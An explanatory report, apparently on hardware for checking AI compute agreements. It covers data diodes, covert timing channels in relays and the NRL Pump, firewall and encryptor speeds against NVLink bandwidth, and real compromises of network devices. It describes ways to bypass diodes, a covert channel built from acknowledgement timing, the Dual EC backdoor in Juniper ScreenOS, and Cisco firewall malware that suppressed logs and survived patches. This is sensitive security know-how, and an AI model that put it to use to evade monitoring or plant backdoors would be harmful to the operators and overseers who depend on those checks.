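Unlike an encryptor, which has to let some information through in both directions, a data diode lets nothing through in one direction because it lacks the hardware to carry it. Researchers have demonstrated ways to defeat a diode, but all of them go around it rather than back through it.

### A link with one fibre missing

Ordinary fibre-optic equipment usually has two fibres, one for each direction. The transceiver at each end has a light source for sending and a light sensor for receiving. *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999) shows how to turn such a link into a diode by connecting the light source on the sending side to the sensor on the receiving side and leaving out the other fibre.

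Most network equipment is designed for two-way links, so anyone building a data diode has to work around some of its features. The sending transceiver won't operate unless its own sensor detects light, so Stevens, who worked for Australia's defence research organisation, added a third transceiver just to shine light at it. Gleeson and Donovan, in *Building and Breaking the Protection Provided by an Optical Data Diode*, describe a laboratory diode modelled on the one at Australia's OPAL research reactor. They had to turn off automatic speed negotiation, which never finishes without a reply, and a safety feature that shuts down any link working in only one direction.

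Fibre suits data diodes better than copper. On older copper Ethernet, a builder can cut the wires for one direction, but newer versions use every wire in both directions. A copper network card can also swap its sending and receiving pins, and the change is not visible from outside. In a two-fibre transceiver, the sending and receiving circuits are visibly separate.

The basic parts of a data diode are cheap. Scott (2015), in *Tactical Data Diodes in Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, priced two converters and a cable at $110, while commercial products for industry could cost more than $100,000. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) still gives the higher figure for some products.

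### Sending without acknowledgements

Most internet traffic uses TCP, a protocol in which the two computers exchange messages before any data moves. The receiver then acknowledges what arrives, so that the sender can resend anything lost. A diode blocks the receiver's messages, so builders put a proxy computer on each side. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes this arrangement for the systems that monitor and control industrial equipment. The proxy on the sending side answers the sender in place of the recipient, then passes the data over the diode, typically using UDP, a simpler protocol that needs no replies. The proxy on the receiving side opens its own connection to the recipient, delivers the data and receives the recipient's replies, which go no further.

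The sender can therefore get an acknowledgement for data that never arrives. Designers reduce this risk in several ways:

- **Serial numbers:** Stevens's software numbered every file and email, so a gap in the sequence showed that something was missing. If the latest message disappears, no later number reveals the gap, so he suggested also sending regular summaries of everything sent.
- **Repetition:** The sender can transmit everything twice, which halves the capacity of the link.
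- **Error correction:** The sender can add packets calculated from the others. With a method called Reed-Solomon coding, for example, it can turn ten packets into twelve, and any ten of them are enough to recover the original data.
- **Larger buffers:** The receiving computer loses packets if they arrive faster than it can store them. Stevens cites an experiment that used 98 percent of a 10 Mb/s link without loss, after the researchers enlarged the buffers and gave the receiving program priority.

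Sending everything twice works well against random losses, reducing a loss rate of one packet in 10,000 to one in 100 million. But an overloaded computer tends to drop many packets in a row, and may lose both copies if they arrive close together. Sending more slowly doesn't always help either. *Implementing Data Diodes* reports cases on both Linux and macOS in which slower transfers were less reliable. Larger packets improved reliability on Linux but could reduce it on macOS.

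When data is lost anyway, the receiving computer can list the missing serial numbers. A person then reports them to the sending side, which has kept copies and sends them again. Stevens rules out sending this request electronically because it could serve as a covert channel. The procedure is tolerable for email but too slow for a training run, where thousands of accelerators would sit idle until a person reported each loss.

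### Unidirectional gateways and the Pump

The glossary entry *Data Diode* from NIST, the American standards institute, lists "data diode" and "unidirectional gateway" as synonyms, but Scott uses "diode" for the simple one-way link and "gateway" for a product that adds a computer on each side. The distinction matters for security because the link has no software to attack, while the computers in most commercial gateways run Linux and need updates.

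The US Naval Research Laboratory's Pump does allow acknowledgements to return. It is designed to move messages reliably from a less classified network to a more classified one while minimising the covert channel that the acknowledgements create (Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, 2005, *The Pump*).

*Covert Channel Elimination Protocols*, by Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues, describes how that channel works in a simple relay. The relay stores each message from Low, acknowledges it, and passes it to High. A spy on the High side can accept messages so slowly that the relay's buffer fills. The relay then has room for a new message only when High accepts an old one, so the spy controls when Low gets its acknowledgements. The spy can use this timing to send bits to Low, for example with a prompt acknowledgement for 0 and a late one for 1.

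In the authors' model, a 1 takes twice as long to send as a 0. If p is the share of 0s, q the share of 1s and C the time that a 0 takes, the spy sends this much information per unit of time:

I = −(p log p + q log q) / (Cp + 2Cq)

The channel carries the most information per symbol when about 62 percent of the symbols are 0s. In practice, Low could recognise only about a quarter of the 1s, mainly because TCP often acknowledges several packets at once. Ogurtsov and colleagues calculated that each acknowledgement carried about 0.1 bits, and with one every 3 milliseconds the channel carried about 33 bits per second. That rate is probably an overestimate, because the 3 milliseconds come from a run without a spy, and a spy's delays slow the acknowledgements down.

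The Pump also stores messages, but it times its acknowledgements to Low using a moving average of High's recent response times, plus a random delay. Low therefore slows to a pace that High can handle, and a single late response from High barely affects the timing that Low sees. In tests by Ogurtsov and colleagues, the Pump was 10 to 12 percent slower than the simple relay.

A patient spy can still shift the moving average by responding slowly for a long time. The Pump's inventors analysed three strategies of this kind, but Ogurtsov and colleagues object that other strategies might leak more. The only general limit they could derive on the leak was the number of bits in the moving average for every packet, which was too high to be useful. Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2012) later derived an upper limit for specific situations.

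Ogurtsov and colleagues proposed a "Quantized Pump" that limits the leak to a rate the designer chooses. Every T seconds, its High half sends its Low half exactly one bit, which tells it to speed up or slow down by a fixed step. The leak can't exceed 1/T bits per second, as long as the halves don't also influence each other through a shared processor or other shared hardware.

| Device | Leak from High to Low | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Reliable delivery? |
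|---|---|---|---|
| Simple relay | About 33 bits per second | 8 seconds | Yes |
| Pump | Lower, but with no precise general limit | Depends on the settings and the spy's strategy | Yes |
| Quantized Pump, T = 10 seconds | At most 0.1 bits per second | At least 43 minutes | Yes |
| Data diode | None | Never | No |

The Quantized Pump needs a large buffer because Low slows down only one step at a time. If L is Low's highest rate, R is the size of each step and T is the time between steps, the buffer must hold up to ½(L/R + 1)LT. For a highest rate of 100 KB/s, steps of 10 KB/s and T = 10 seconds, that is 5.5 MB. With the same L/R and T, a 400 Gb/s link would need 2.75 TB.

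### Ways around the diode

Scott knew of no reported case in which someone had made a diode carry traffic both ways. This is weaker evidence that diodes can't be bypassed than it sounds, because many protect military and nuclear networks, whose operators have little reason to publish a breach. He also notes that hackers can't easily get an industrial gateway to practise on.

According to Stevens, a data diode's protection depends on two physical facts that an inspector can check: no fibre runs back to the sending side, and nobody has replaced the receiving sensor with a part that can also transmit. Malicious software on both computers changes neither fact. Curt Nilsen, who designed a diode at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said that data can't go back unless the photodetector becomes a light source.

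The simplest way to bypass a data diode is to connect the two networks somewhere else. Someone with access to the building could add a cable, or use a route the designers overlooked, such as a shared maintenance network. A more capable intruder could put equipment into the line, alter the traffic on its way to the diode, and carry replies back along a separate path. In each case the diode still works but no longer separates the networks. Stevens therefore says that a diode usually needs physical protection.

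Gleeson and Donovan built a small device that someone could hide inside a computer on the protected side, for example by intercepting it during delivery. The device receives commands by radio and enters them as if an operator were typing. An attacker who also controlled the other side could send the results out through the diode, and so communicate in both directions. The attack depends on staff leaving the computer logged in, and it would work equally well on a network with no outside connection.

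Monta Elkins, a security researcher, did something similar without extra hardware. Archer News' *Trying to break the “unbreakable”* describes his demonstration on a miniature nuclear plant with a homemade diode. He put malware on the computers at both ends of the diode to make them work as small radios, then used the radio link to shut down the model's cooling. Two makers of commercial diodes, Owl and Waterfall, replied that their products were more complex and not vulnerable. A third, Advenica, said its design took such attacks into account. Elkins didn't test their products, and complexity alone is no reason to trust a diode. But his attack needs malware already on the protected computer, so it is better evidence of what an intruder can do after getting in than of how to get in. Elkins still recommends using diodes.

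An installer can create a second channel by putting the extra transceiver that supplies the light in the wrong place. Gleeson and Donovan advise mounting it on the sending side's equipment, or at least powering it from there. They describe misplacement as a hazard but don't report any case in which it happened. Stevens warns against transceivers that send and receive through the same optical part, since these can use a single fibre in both directions.

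A diode doesn't stop harmful content from traveling in the permitted direction. A virus that enters a secret network this way can destroy data or overload the network, but it can't send secrets back through the diode, and the attacker gets no sign of whether the attack worked. Stevens recommends packet filters and virus checkers, which don't provide as much assurance as the diode. Operators usually don't point a diode from a more classified network to a less classified one, because malicious software or a careless employee could send secrets out through it.

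### What an evaluation assumes

A manufacturer submitting a product for security evaluation writes a "security target", which sets out the product's claimed protections and the conditions under which they hold. *Security Target OPSWAT NetWall Optical Diode* (Fernández Otero, 2024) makes three main claims for a commercial diode: information flows only from the sending network to the receiving one, the receiving network can't learn the sending network's internal addresses, and a faulty new configuration won't take effect. The document doesn't claim that data will arrive. The diode's sending transceivers lack the parts for receiving, its receiving transceivers lack the parts for sending, and the two halves have separate power supplies.

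The evaluation excludes much of the product, including the web interface for administrators and the software that translates industrial protocols. This is reasonable for a diode, since a flaw in the translation software can't make the light travel in the other direction. In a device that inspects AI workloads, the software that interprets the traffic would enforce the rule, so evaluators would have to examine it closely.

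The target also calls for testing against highly capable attackers, but three assumptions limit what those attackers can do. None of them would be safe if the device had to constrain the owner of an AI chip:

| Fernández Otero's assumption | Situation with an AI chip |
|---|---|
| People with authorised physical access won't try to circumvent the device | The owner's staff have access, and the owner may want the device to fail |
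| The equipment and its fibre are in a secure building | The owner controls the building |
| No other connection joins the two networks | The owner designs the network and can rewire it |

The first assumption rules out an employee bypassing the diode by plugging in another cable, which takes no skill. An ordinary diode relies on trusted staff to prevent this. Someone using a diode to constrain an owner would instead need the secure enclosure, independent inspections, or both.

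### Why direction is an easy rule to enforce

At least one commercial diode came out of arms control work. Sandia's *One-way network link keeps systems secure* explains that Nilsen was working on ways to monitor nuclear material and wanted to make unclassified information available to people on both classified and unclassified computers. The company that became Owl first licensed the technology in 1998. The idea is older, since Stevens cites a 1988 paper on "digital diodes".

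A diode could have a similar role in checking AI agreements. It could carry measurements from a data centre to an inspector without giving the inspector's network a way in. It could also bring new rules to a guarantee processor without letting the regulator extract the owner's secrets through it. If it carried measurements out, the owner would still need to check what they revealed, and the inspector would need another way to confirm that they were true. A diode would not work on the main links between accelerators, because the chips have to exchange results in both directions.

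The diode's rule is unusually easy to enforce because it corresponds to a part that is either present or absent. The rule also makes it possible to produce strong evidence that a device is secure. DST Group, the successor to Stevens's organisation, reports on its *Starlight* page that a related product, the Interactive Link, became in 2005 the first security device certified at the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international evaluation scheme. The certification required mathematical proofs that the design met its security objectives.

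Hardware can also enforce some rules about quantity, since a slow link can't carry more than its maximum rate. But no physical part can block only the training runs that are too large, because the light pulses of a permitted run look just like those of a forbidden one. To tell the runs apart, a device has to read the traffic, combine evidence from many chips, and apply a definition of what is forbidden. This requires a processor and software, which the owner can try to fool without touching the hardware.

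## How fast can inline devices run?

A data diode's one-way rule needs no processing, so the rule itself never slows the link. A device that encrypts, filters or reads packets must process them as fast as they arrive. Devices that perform a fixed operation on every bit, such as encryptors, now run at about the speed of the fastest network links. Firewalls that inspect packet contents in depth are several times slower. The links between AI chips are faster than either kind of device.

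### The packet budget

The smallest Ethernet packet is 64 bytes long, or 84 bytes including framing and the gap between packets. At 100 Gb/s, such packets can arrive 148.8 million times a second, or one every 6.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A 3 GHz processor core runs for about 20 clock cycles in that time. Fetching one value from main memory takes very roughly 100 nanoseconds, so about 15 more packets would arrive while the core waited. An IPsec device has to look up a policy and a key for each packet, so a single core that fetched them from main memory would fall behind almost at once.

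| Link speed | Smallest packets per second | Time for each smallest packet | Time for each full-size packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 14.9 million | 67 ns | 1,230 ns |
| 100 Gb/s | 148.8 million | 6.7 ns | 123 ns |
| 400 Gb/s | 595 million | 1.7 ns | 31 ns |
| 800 Gb/s | 1.19 billion | 0.84 ns | 15 ns |

Most real traffic consists of longer packets, which leave more time to process each one. But an attacker can send a flood of tiny packets, so a device that keeps up only with average traffic doesn't truly run at line rate. Makers usually publish figures for several packet sizes. Fortinet is one of the largest American firewall makers, and its data sheet *FortiGate 3800G Series* covers a current high-end model. According to the data sheet, the device filters 795 Gb/s of 1,518-byte packets but only 453 Gb/s of 64-byte ones, and it can handle at most 679.5 million small packets a second.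 If that limit holds at every packet size, the firewall can't reach its top speed with packets shorter than about 126 bytes.

Even so, the firewall finishes a packet every 1.5 nanoseconds. The budget sets how often a device must finish a packet, but each packet can spend much longer inside. Packets move through the hardware in stages, as on an assembly line, and several lines run side by side. Fortinet gives a delay of 3.53 microseconds (millionths of a second) for small packets. If the delay is the same at full load, about 2,400 packets are inside the firewall at any moment.

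### How firewalls reached line rate

The simplest firewall program compares each packet with its rules one at a time until one matches, so a longer list takes longer to search. The FortiGate 3800G accepts up to 400,000 rules. Designers can speed up this search with ternary content-addressable memory (TCAM), a memory chip that compares a packet's header with all its stored entries at once. Each position in an entry can hold 0, 1 or "don't care", so one entry can cover a whole block of addresses. But every entry uses power during every search, and a single range can take several entries. A rule for port numbers 1024 to 65535, for example, takes six.

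A firewall can also avoid most of the searching by checking only the first packet of a connection against the rules and recording the connection in a table. Later packets then need only a quick lookup in that table, which special hardware can do without involving the main processor. This technique, called offloading established connections, greatly speeds up a long download but barely helps a connection of three packets, because setting up the connection is still slow. Fortinet sells a licence that moves the set-up into hardware too, and quotes 7 million new connections a second with it, compared with 1.11 million without.

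Fast inline devices usually use a custom chip or a network processor. A custom chip (also called an ASIC) has circuits for a fixed set of tasks, which makes it fast and efficient, but the maker can't change those circuits after manufacture. A network processor has many small cores with instructions for handling packets, so its maker can reprogram it, but it is usually somewhat slower. The two categories overlap, and Fortinet uses both terms for its own chips. In its 3800G, a chip called the NP7 sits on the traffic's path and speeds up filtering, connection set-up and encrypted tunnels. A second chip, the CP10, works beside the main processor. It speeds up decryption and pattern matching, and does a first check for signs of intrusion before software inspects the traffic in more detail.

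The remaining work goes to ordinary processor cores running in parallel. The firewall usually assigns each connection to one core, so that the packets stay in order and the core can track the connection's state. This works well for an office with thousands of small connections but badly for one enormous connection, called an elephant flow, because a single core has to handle all of it. AI training tends to produce a few very large flows, so adding cores would help less with that traffic. Fortinet lists handling elephant flows among the tasks it gives to the NP7.

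Makers can apply the same idea to whole modules. The larger firewall in Fortinet's *FortiGate 7000F Series* divides traffic among up to ten processor modules in one chassis:

| Work | One module | Six modules | Ten modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain filtering | 396 Gb/s | 1,890 Gb/s | 1,890 Gb/s |
| Full threat inspection | 52 Gb/s | 312 Gb/s | 520 Gb/s |
| Inspection of encrypted web traffic | 54 Gb/s | 324 Gb/s | 540 Gb/s |

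Inspection speed is exactly proportional to the number of modules. Plain filtering stops getting faster at or before six modules, so something else in the chassis must limit it, probably the parts that connect the modules to the network. The full chassis weighs about 200 kg and uses about 8.3 kilowatts on average.

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture by loading a new configuration. An FPGA runs at a lower clock speed than a custom chip but can do many operations in each clock cycle. One that takes in 512 bits per cycle and runs at 300 million cycles a second handles about 154 Gb/s. FPGAs suit encryption, header filtering and some pattern matching, especially in products that sell too few units to justify a custom chip. If a constraining device used an FPGA, a regulator could repair a flaw without replacing the hardware, but the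 owner could try to load a configuration that leaves out the rule.

### The price of depth

The 3800G slows down as it does more with each packet:

| Work | Throughput | Share of plain filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Plain filtering, 1,518-byte packets | 795 Gb/s | 100% |
| Intrusion prevention | 250 Gb/s | 31% |
| IPsec encryption, 512-byte packets | 210 Gb/s | 26% |
| Full threat protection | 200 Gb/s | 25% |
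| Inspection of TLS traffic | 120 Gb/s | 15% |

Plain filtering checks mainly the header. Intrusion prevention also compares the contents with signatures of known attacks, of which Fortinet has more than 18,000. Full threat protection adds malware scanning and identifies the application that sent the data. Inspecting traffic encrypted with TLS, which protects most web pages, takes more work because the firewall has to pose as the website to the user's computer, decrypt the data, inspect it and encrypt it again before sending it on. The user's computer must already trust the firewall's certificate, which an employer can arrange on its own machines. The 3800G can start 114,000 inspected TLS connections a second, about a tenth of its rate for ordinary connections.

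These figures are all the manufacturer's maximums. The TLS test includes intrusion prevention but apparently not malware scanning, so full threat protection of encrypted traffic would probably run below 120 Gb/s. Each of the 3800G's four 400 Gb/s ports can alone bring in data twice as fast as the firewall can fully inspect it.

The speed gap between plain filtering and full inspection has narrowed, however. The 3800G's predecessor in Fortinet's *FortiGate 3700F Series* filtered 589 Gb/s and fully inspected 75 Gb/s, a ratio of about eight to one. The 3800G's ratio is four to one, because full inspection became 2.7 times faster while plain filtering gained only about a third. The ratio also varies widely between makers. In a comparison that Fortinet (2026) published to promote a different model, Check Point's 29100 filters 365 Gb/s and inspects 60, while Palo Alto Networks' PA-5540 filters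 150 and inspects 90. Fortinet chose the rivals and the measures, and firewall makers don't all test in the same way, so the comparison shows little about which product is best. It shows that a maker can bring the two speeds closer together, though the PA-5540, which has the smallest gap here, is also much slower at plain filtering.

Fortinet also sells the 3800G for use with AI. DQIndia's *Fortinet debuts AI Data Center security stack with new FortiGate 3800G* describes a package meant to protect everything from data pipelines to GPU clusters. The firewall's data ports are all Ethernet, so it can guard the network around a group of accelerators but can't be placed on the NVLink connections inside the group.

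### Encryptors from 10 megabits to 800 gigabits

Encryptors have sped up more steadily, although for years they slowed the networks they protected. In the early 2000s, the US Department of Defense was building a fibre network, the Global Information Grid Bandwidth Expansion, to connect its main sites. *Issues Associated with the Global Information Grid Bandwidth Expansion* (Congressional Budget Office, 2005) reported that the network's first encryptors ran at 100 Mb/s and delivered about 80 Mb/s. The next ones ran at 1 Gb/s and delivered 800 to 900 Mb/s, while the network's sites in the continental United States had an average capacity of 120 Gb/s each.

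The budget office assumed four encryptors at each site. It estimated that the new network would have 80 times the total capacity of the old one, but only twice the capacity for encrypted traffic with the slower encryptors, or ten times with the faster ones. More encryptors in parallel would have raised the encrypted capacity further but required more money and space. Encryption also lengthened each packet, by about 60 bytes in the mode that hides the original addresses. This adds 4 percent to a 1,500-byte packet but more than doubles a 40-byte one.

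| Period | Device | Speed in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2000 | First TACLANE, for internet packets | 10 Mb/s |
| 2004 | Encryptor for ATM cells | 10 Gb/s |
| 2005 | Internet-packet encryptor for the Pentagon's new network | 1 Gb/s, of which 800 to 900 Mb/s was usable |
| 2007 | L-3's KG-245X, for internet packets | 10 Gb/s |
| 2024 | TACLANE with two 400 Gb/s modules, for Ethernet | Up to 800 Gb/s, according to its maker |

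The first and last rows come from *History of TACLANE Timeline*, published by General Dynamics Mission Systems, which makes the encryptors. The 2007 certification comes from *The need for speed*, a 2008 Defense One article. No certified encryptor for internet packets was faster than that one at the time.

A 10 Gb/s encryptor for ATM, an older type of network, received certification two and a half years before one for internet packets. ATM cuts all traffic into 53-byte cells and sets up the path before sending, so a device can treat every cell in much the same way. Internet packets vary in length, and consecutive ones may need different keys. An executive at Viasat told Defense One that the hard part was everything around the cipher, not its speed, because encryptors for internet packets, unlike older ones for a single line between two points, may have to change keys or algorithms from one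 packet to the next.

The fastest encryptors today also do the simplest job. General Dynamics' 800 Gb/s device encrypts Ethernet frames, so it doesn't have to find the right distant encryptor for each internet address. The fastest internet-packet encryptor on the company's timeline runs at 10 Gb/s, and Viasat's KG-255X, a field model, handles 1 Gb/s each way. So part of the rise from 10 Mb/s to 800 Gb/s came from encrypting Ethernet frames instead of internet packets.

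The cipher itself is easy to speed up. AES, the most widely used public cipher, works on blocks of 16 bytes. In a common arrangement called counter mode, each block is encrypted independently, so doubling the number of circuits doubles the speed. A circuit that completes one block per clock cycle at 1 GHz encrypts 128 Gb/s, and seven of them are enough for 800 Gb/s in one direction.

General Dynamics Mission Systems now describes an encryptor family that runs at up to 800 Gb/s as NSA certified. The company announced the work on the 400 Gb/s module in *GD Mission Systems Receives NSA Contract for High Assurance Ethernet Encryptor* (2022). In *TACLANE ES-10 High Speed Ethernet Encryptor KG185A* (2023), it reported that the 10 Gb/s model had its certificate. The 100 and 400 Gb/s modules were still to come at that point.

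### How the chip links compare

These speeds and NVLink's are stated differently. Network engineers count bits, while NVIDIA counts bytes for NVLink and adds the two directions together. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE E-Series Enterprise Security Solutions* lists the same module as 400 Gb/s full duplex, meaning 400 Gb/s in each direction at once, and as 800 Gb/s aggregate. The aggregate figure equals 100 GB/s, one ninth of the H100's 900 GB/s.

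The H100's 900 GB/s is 450 GB/s in each direction, or 3.6 Tb/s. Dividing that by 0.8 Tb/s gives 4.5 encryptors for each chip. Rubin's 3 TB/s is 12 Tb/s in each direction, or 15 encryptors for each chip:

| Link | Speed in each direction | 800 Gb/s encryptors needed per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H100, host link (PCIe) | 0.5 Tb/s | 0.6 |
| H100, NVLink | 3.6 Tb/s | 4.5 |
| Rubin, host link (PCIe) | 1 Tb/s | 1.3 |
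| Rubin, cluster network | 1.8 Tb/s | 2.3 |
| Rubin, NVLink | 12 Tb/s | 15 |

Protecting all the NVLink connections of a 72-chip Rubin rack this way would take 1,080 encryptors. Each one fills one rack slot, according to General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions*. A common rack has 42 slots, so one rack of AI chips would need about 26 racks of encryptors. This calculation shows only the size of the gap, because the encryptors are built for Ethernet and couldn't connect to NVLink. Protecting the cluster network at the edge of the rack would take 162 encryptors, or about four racks. That is still impractical, but better hardware could plausibly close a gap of that size.

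Encryptors have gained on NVLink in recent years. General Dynamics announced in 2022 that its new device would be more than eight times as fast as any certified encryptor then available. This implies a previous maximum of about 100 Gb/s in each direction, the speed of the device in Viasat's *KG-142*. An H100, released that year, would have needed 36 of the 100 Gb/s encryptors, while a Rubin chip needs 15 of the current ones. The improvement came mostly from one product, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

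The gap is much wider for inspection. The 3800G handles 200 Gb/s with full threat protection, so inspecting one direction of an H100's NVLink traffic would take 18 of these firewalls, and one direction of a Rubin chip's would take 60. At the firewall's average power, those 60 would draw about 90 kilowatts, while the chip itself uses a few kilowatts at most.

A device built for NVLink would do better than these boxes, which carry power supplies, fans and general-purpose processors that the job may not need. A modern chip could probably hold enough cipher circuits easily, since 94 of them at 128 Gb/s each would cover one direction of a Rubin chip's NVLink. Moving 12 Tb/s into a separate device and out again would be harder, because each crossing needs its own high-speed connections, which take up space and power.

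### Delay

Even a device with enough throughput can slow a computation by adding delay to each message. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so the 3800G's 3.53 microseconds add as much delay as 700 metres of cable. The larger 7000F adds 7.5 microseconds, equivalent to 1.5 km of cable. These delays are too short to notice when loading a web page, but they can slow accelerators in one group, which sit within metres of each other and exchange messages constantly.

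The slowdown depends on message size. An H100 sending at 450 GB/s needs 2.2 microseconds for 1 MB, so a device with the 3800G's delay would make that transfer take 2.6 times as long. For 1 GB, which takes 2.2 milliseconds, the same delay adds less than 0.2 percent. At about 160 MB it adds 1 percent, the lower end of the cost increase that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would tolerate. Programmers can hide some of the delay by letting chips compute while messages are in transit, but not when the next step depends on the message.

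Encryption adds much less delay on faster links. A receiver that checks each packet for tampering before releasing it must wait for the whole packet to arrive. A 1,500-byte packet takes 1.2 microseconds to arrive at 10 Gb/s but only 15 nanoseconds at 800 Gb/s. The cipher circuits may add a similar amount. Viasat advertises "near-zero" delay for the KG-142, which is plausible given these numbers.

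### Encrypting and understanding

An encryptor performs the same steps whatever data a packet contains, so its designer can calculate its speed in advance and the sender can't slow it by choosing awkward data. A firewall that inspects content does more work on some data than on other data. A suspicious pattern may begin in one packet and end in another, so the firewall has to store and reassemble the stream. Some data also matches the beginning of many signatures and takes longer to rule out. An attacker can send traffic designed to overload the firewall, and the owner of an AI chip could do the same to a device that inspects traffic on the chip's links.

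Firewall signatures would also be of little use on NVLink. They describe known attacks, and no short pattern in the traffic between accelerators marks a training run as too large. A device on such a link could still use fixed operations to count bytes, cap the data rate, allow connections only between listed chips, and calculate a short cryptographic fingerprint of the traffic for someone to check later. Like encryption, these tasks don't require the device to understand the data, so designers can speed them up by adding circuits.

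A slower processor could then examine a sample. A device that could read 200 Gb/s of a Rubin chip's NVLink traffic would see about 1.7 percent of one direction. That may be enough to characterise a training run that repeats similar exchanges for weeks, provided the owner can't predict when the device will sample. But the device would miss a single short message, such as a stolen key, about 98 times out of 100.

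## How have firewalls and encryptors themselves been compromised?

Taking over a firewall gives an intruder more than taking over an ordinary office computer. The traffic passing through the firewall often includes staff passwords. Its main program usually has full control of the machine, and it has to interpret whatever strangers on the internet send. Companies run security software on laptops and servers to spot intruders, but they generally can't install it on a firewall. They depend on the firewall's own logs, which an intruder can alter.

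### How many intrusions start at the edge

Security firms use "edge devices" to mean firewalls, routers and other equipment at the boundary between a private network and the internet. The category includes VPN gateways, which are encryptors that let remote staff or distant offices reach a private network over the internet. Many firewalls also serve as VPN gateways.

Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes a yearly study of data breaches. In the 2026 edition, 31 percent of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw (Verizon, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026). Flaws overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the study's 19 years, in data running from November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Google's incident response firm Mandiant found a similar share, 32 percent, for 2025,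 and flaws have led in its data for six years in a row (Mandiant, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026). The two histories may differ because Mandiant investigates targeted attacks, while Verizon combines data from many contributors.

Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report counts flaws in edge devices separately from flaws in other software. DomainTools (2025) reports that 20 percent of the breaches in that edition involved exploited flaws, and that 22 percent of the exploited flaws were in VPN and edge devices. This suggests that flaws in these devices were involved in very roughly 4 percent of all breaches. The share has probably grown since. Eclypsium (2026), a security vendor with an interest in the subject, considers the growth in attacks on network equipment the 2026 edition's most important finding for network operators.

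Flaws in edge devices also stay unpatched for a long time. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* reports that organisations fully patched barely half of the edge flaws in the 2025 edition of Verizon's DBIR, and took a median of 32 days to do it. Mandiant found that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days overall but 122 days in espionage cases.

### A master key in ScreenOS

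On 17 December 2015, Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls and VPN gateways. One piece of code let an outsider log in as an administrator, and another let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic. Juniper explained little else, so outside researchers reconstructed the story by taking apart dozens of old versions of the software. The fullest account is by Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*

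A VPN gateway makes its secret keys with a random number generator. ScreenOS used one called Dual EC, which the NSA had designed and NIST had made a standard. Dual EC has two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve, and a secret internal number s that changes at every step. The generator takes its output from sQ and its next internal number from sP. Suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then

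d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

Anyone who knows d can multiply one output by it to get the next internal number, which determines all later outputs. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate d from P and Q, but whoever chooses Q can do so in a way that lets them learn d.

Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS in October 2008, with its own value for the constant Q, whose origin it has never explained. The company later said that ScreenOS fed the output into a second generator, which would have hidden it from eavesdroppers. But the 2008 release contained a programming error that kept the second generator from running. The same release lengthened a random value that the gateway sends openly at the start of each connection, from 20 bytes to 32. An eavesdropper needs about 26 bytes of raw output to use the master key, so the old value would have been too short. As far as Checkoway and colleagues could tell,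 Juniper's own engineers made all these changes.

By August 2012, an intruder had replaced Q with a different point in Juniper's source code. The intruder also changed the expected answer in the generator's self-test, so the test still passed. Juniper distributed the altered Q in its official releases until December 2015. Nobody could have found the altered Q by testing a device, because the output looks equally random whichever Q is used. By April 2013, someone had also added the fixed administrator password.

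To confirm the analysis, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper gateway, installed their own Q, and decrypted three differently configured VPN connections using only the packets captured from each one. They don't say how many devices were affected, but Juniper's customers included the US federal government.

The researcher Willem Pinckaers found the error that disabled the second generator. Five days after Juniper's announcement, Matthew Green, a co-author of the later paper, explained on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2015) that the error was in versions from both before and after the unauthorised change. Juniper's first repair only replaced the intruder's Q with its own, which would have left the traffic readable to anyone who knew the matching d. Juniper did not promise to remove Dual EC until the press had covered the outside research.

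### The Cisco campaigns

In May 2025, several government agencies asked Cisco to help investigate attacks on its ASA 5500-X firewalls. Cisco (2025) found that the attackers had combined previously unknown flaws in the firewall's web service for VPN users, which let them take full control of the firewall without a password. Cisco linked the attacks to ArcaneDoor, a campaign it had reported in early 2024 and that CyberScoop describes as espionage aimed at devices on the edge of networks.

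*RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, analyses malware found on firewalls that had all the patches then available. The firewalls were models from 2012 that didn't check whether their start-up software was genuine, so the attackers could hide a program there, RayInitiator, which survived reboots and upgrades. A second program, LINE VIPER, copied login traffic, recorded the commands that administrators typed, and let the attackers' own computers connect without authentication. It received instructions hidden in what looked like ordinary VPN login requests.

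LINE VIPER was also harder to detect than the attackers' 2024 malware, which had turned logging off completely. LINE VIPER suppressed only selected log messages, and it hid the attackers' packet captures when administrators listed the captures running on the firewall. Cisco also reports that the attackers sometimes crashed a firewall on purpose to prevent diagnosis.

Cisco released fixes on 25 September 2025. Four days later, the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks security problems on the internet, still counted more than 48,800 unpatched addresses, according to TechRadar's *Around 50,000 Cisco firewalls are vulnerable to attack, so patch now* (2025). The attackers probably entered far fewer firewalls than that. CISA, the US agency responsible for the security of civilian government networks, reported in its *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower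 Device Vulnerabilities* (2025) that some organisations wrongly believed they had patched.

### Access that outlasted the patch

In November 2025, Cisco still had no evidence of a break-in on its newer models. These have Secure Boot, which checks the digital signature on start-up software before running it. Only the holder of a secret key can make such a signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. Cisco said with "high confidence" that upgrading would stop the attackers.

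On 23 April 2026, CISA and the NCSC published an analysis of FIRESTARTER, malware for Cisco's newer Firepower and Secure Firewall devices. The attackers had to get in before the owner installed the September fixes, but CISA (2026) warned that the malware survives those fixes and lets attackers return without using the original flaws again. According to Cisco (2026), it hides in the base operating system underneath the firewall software and affects seven product series.

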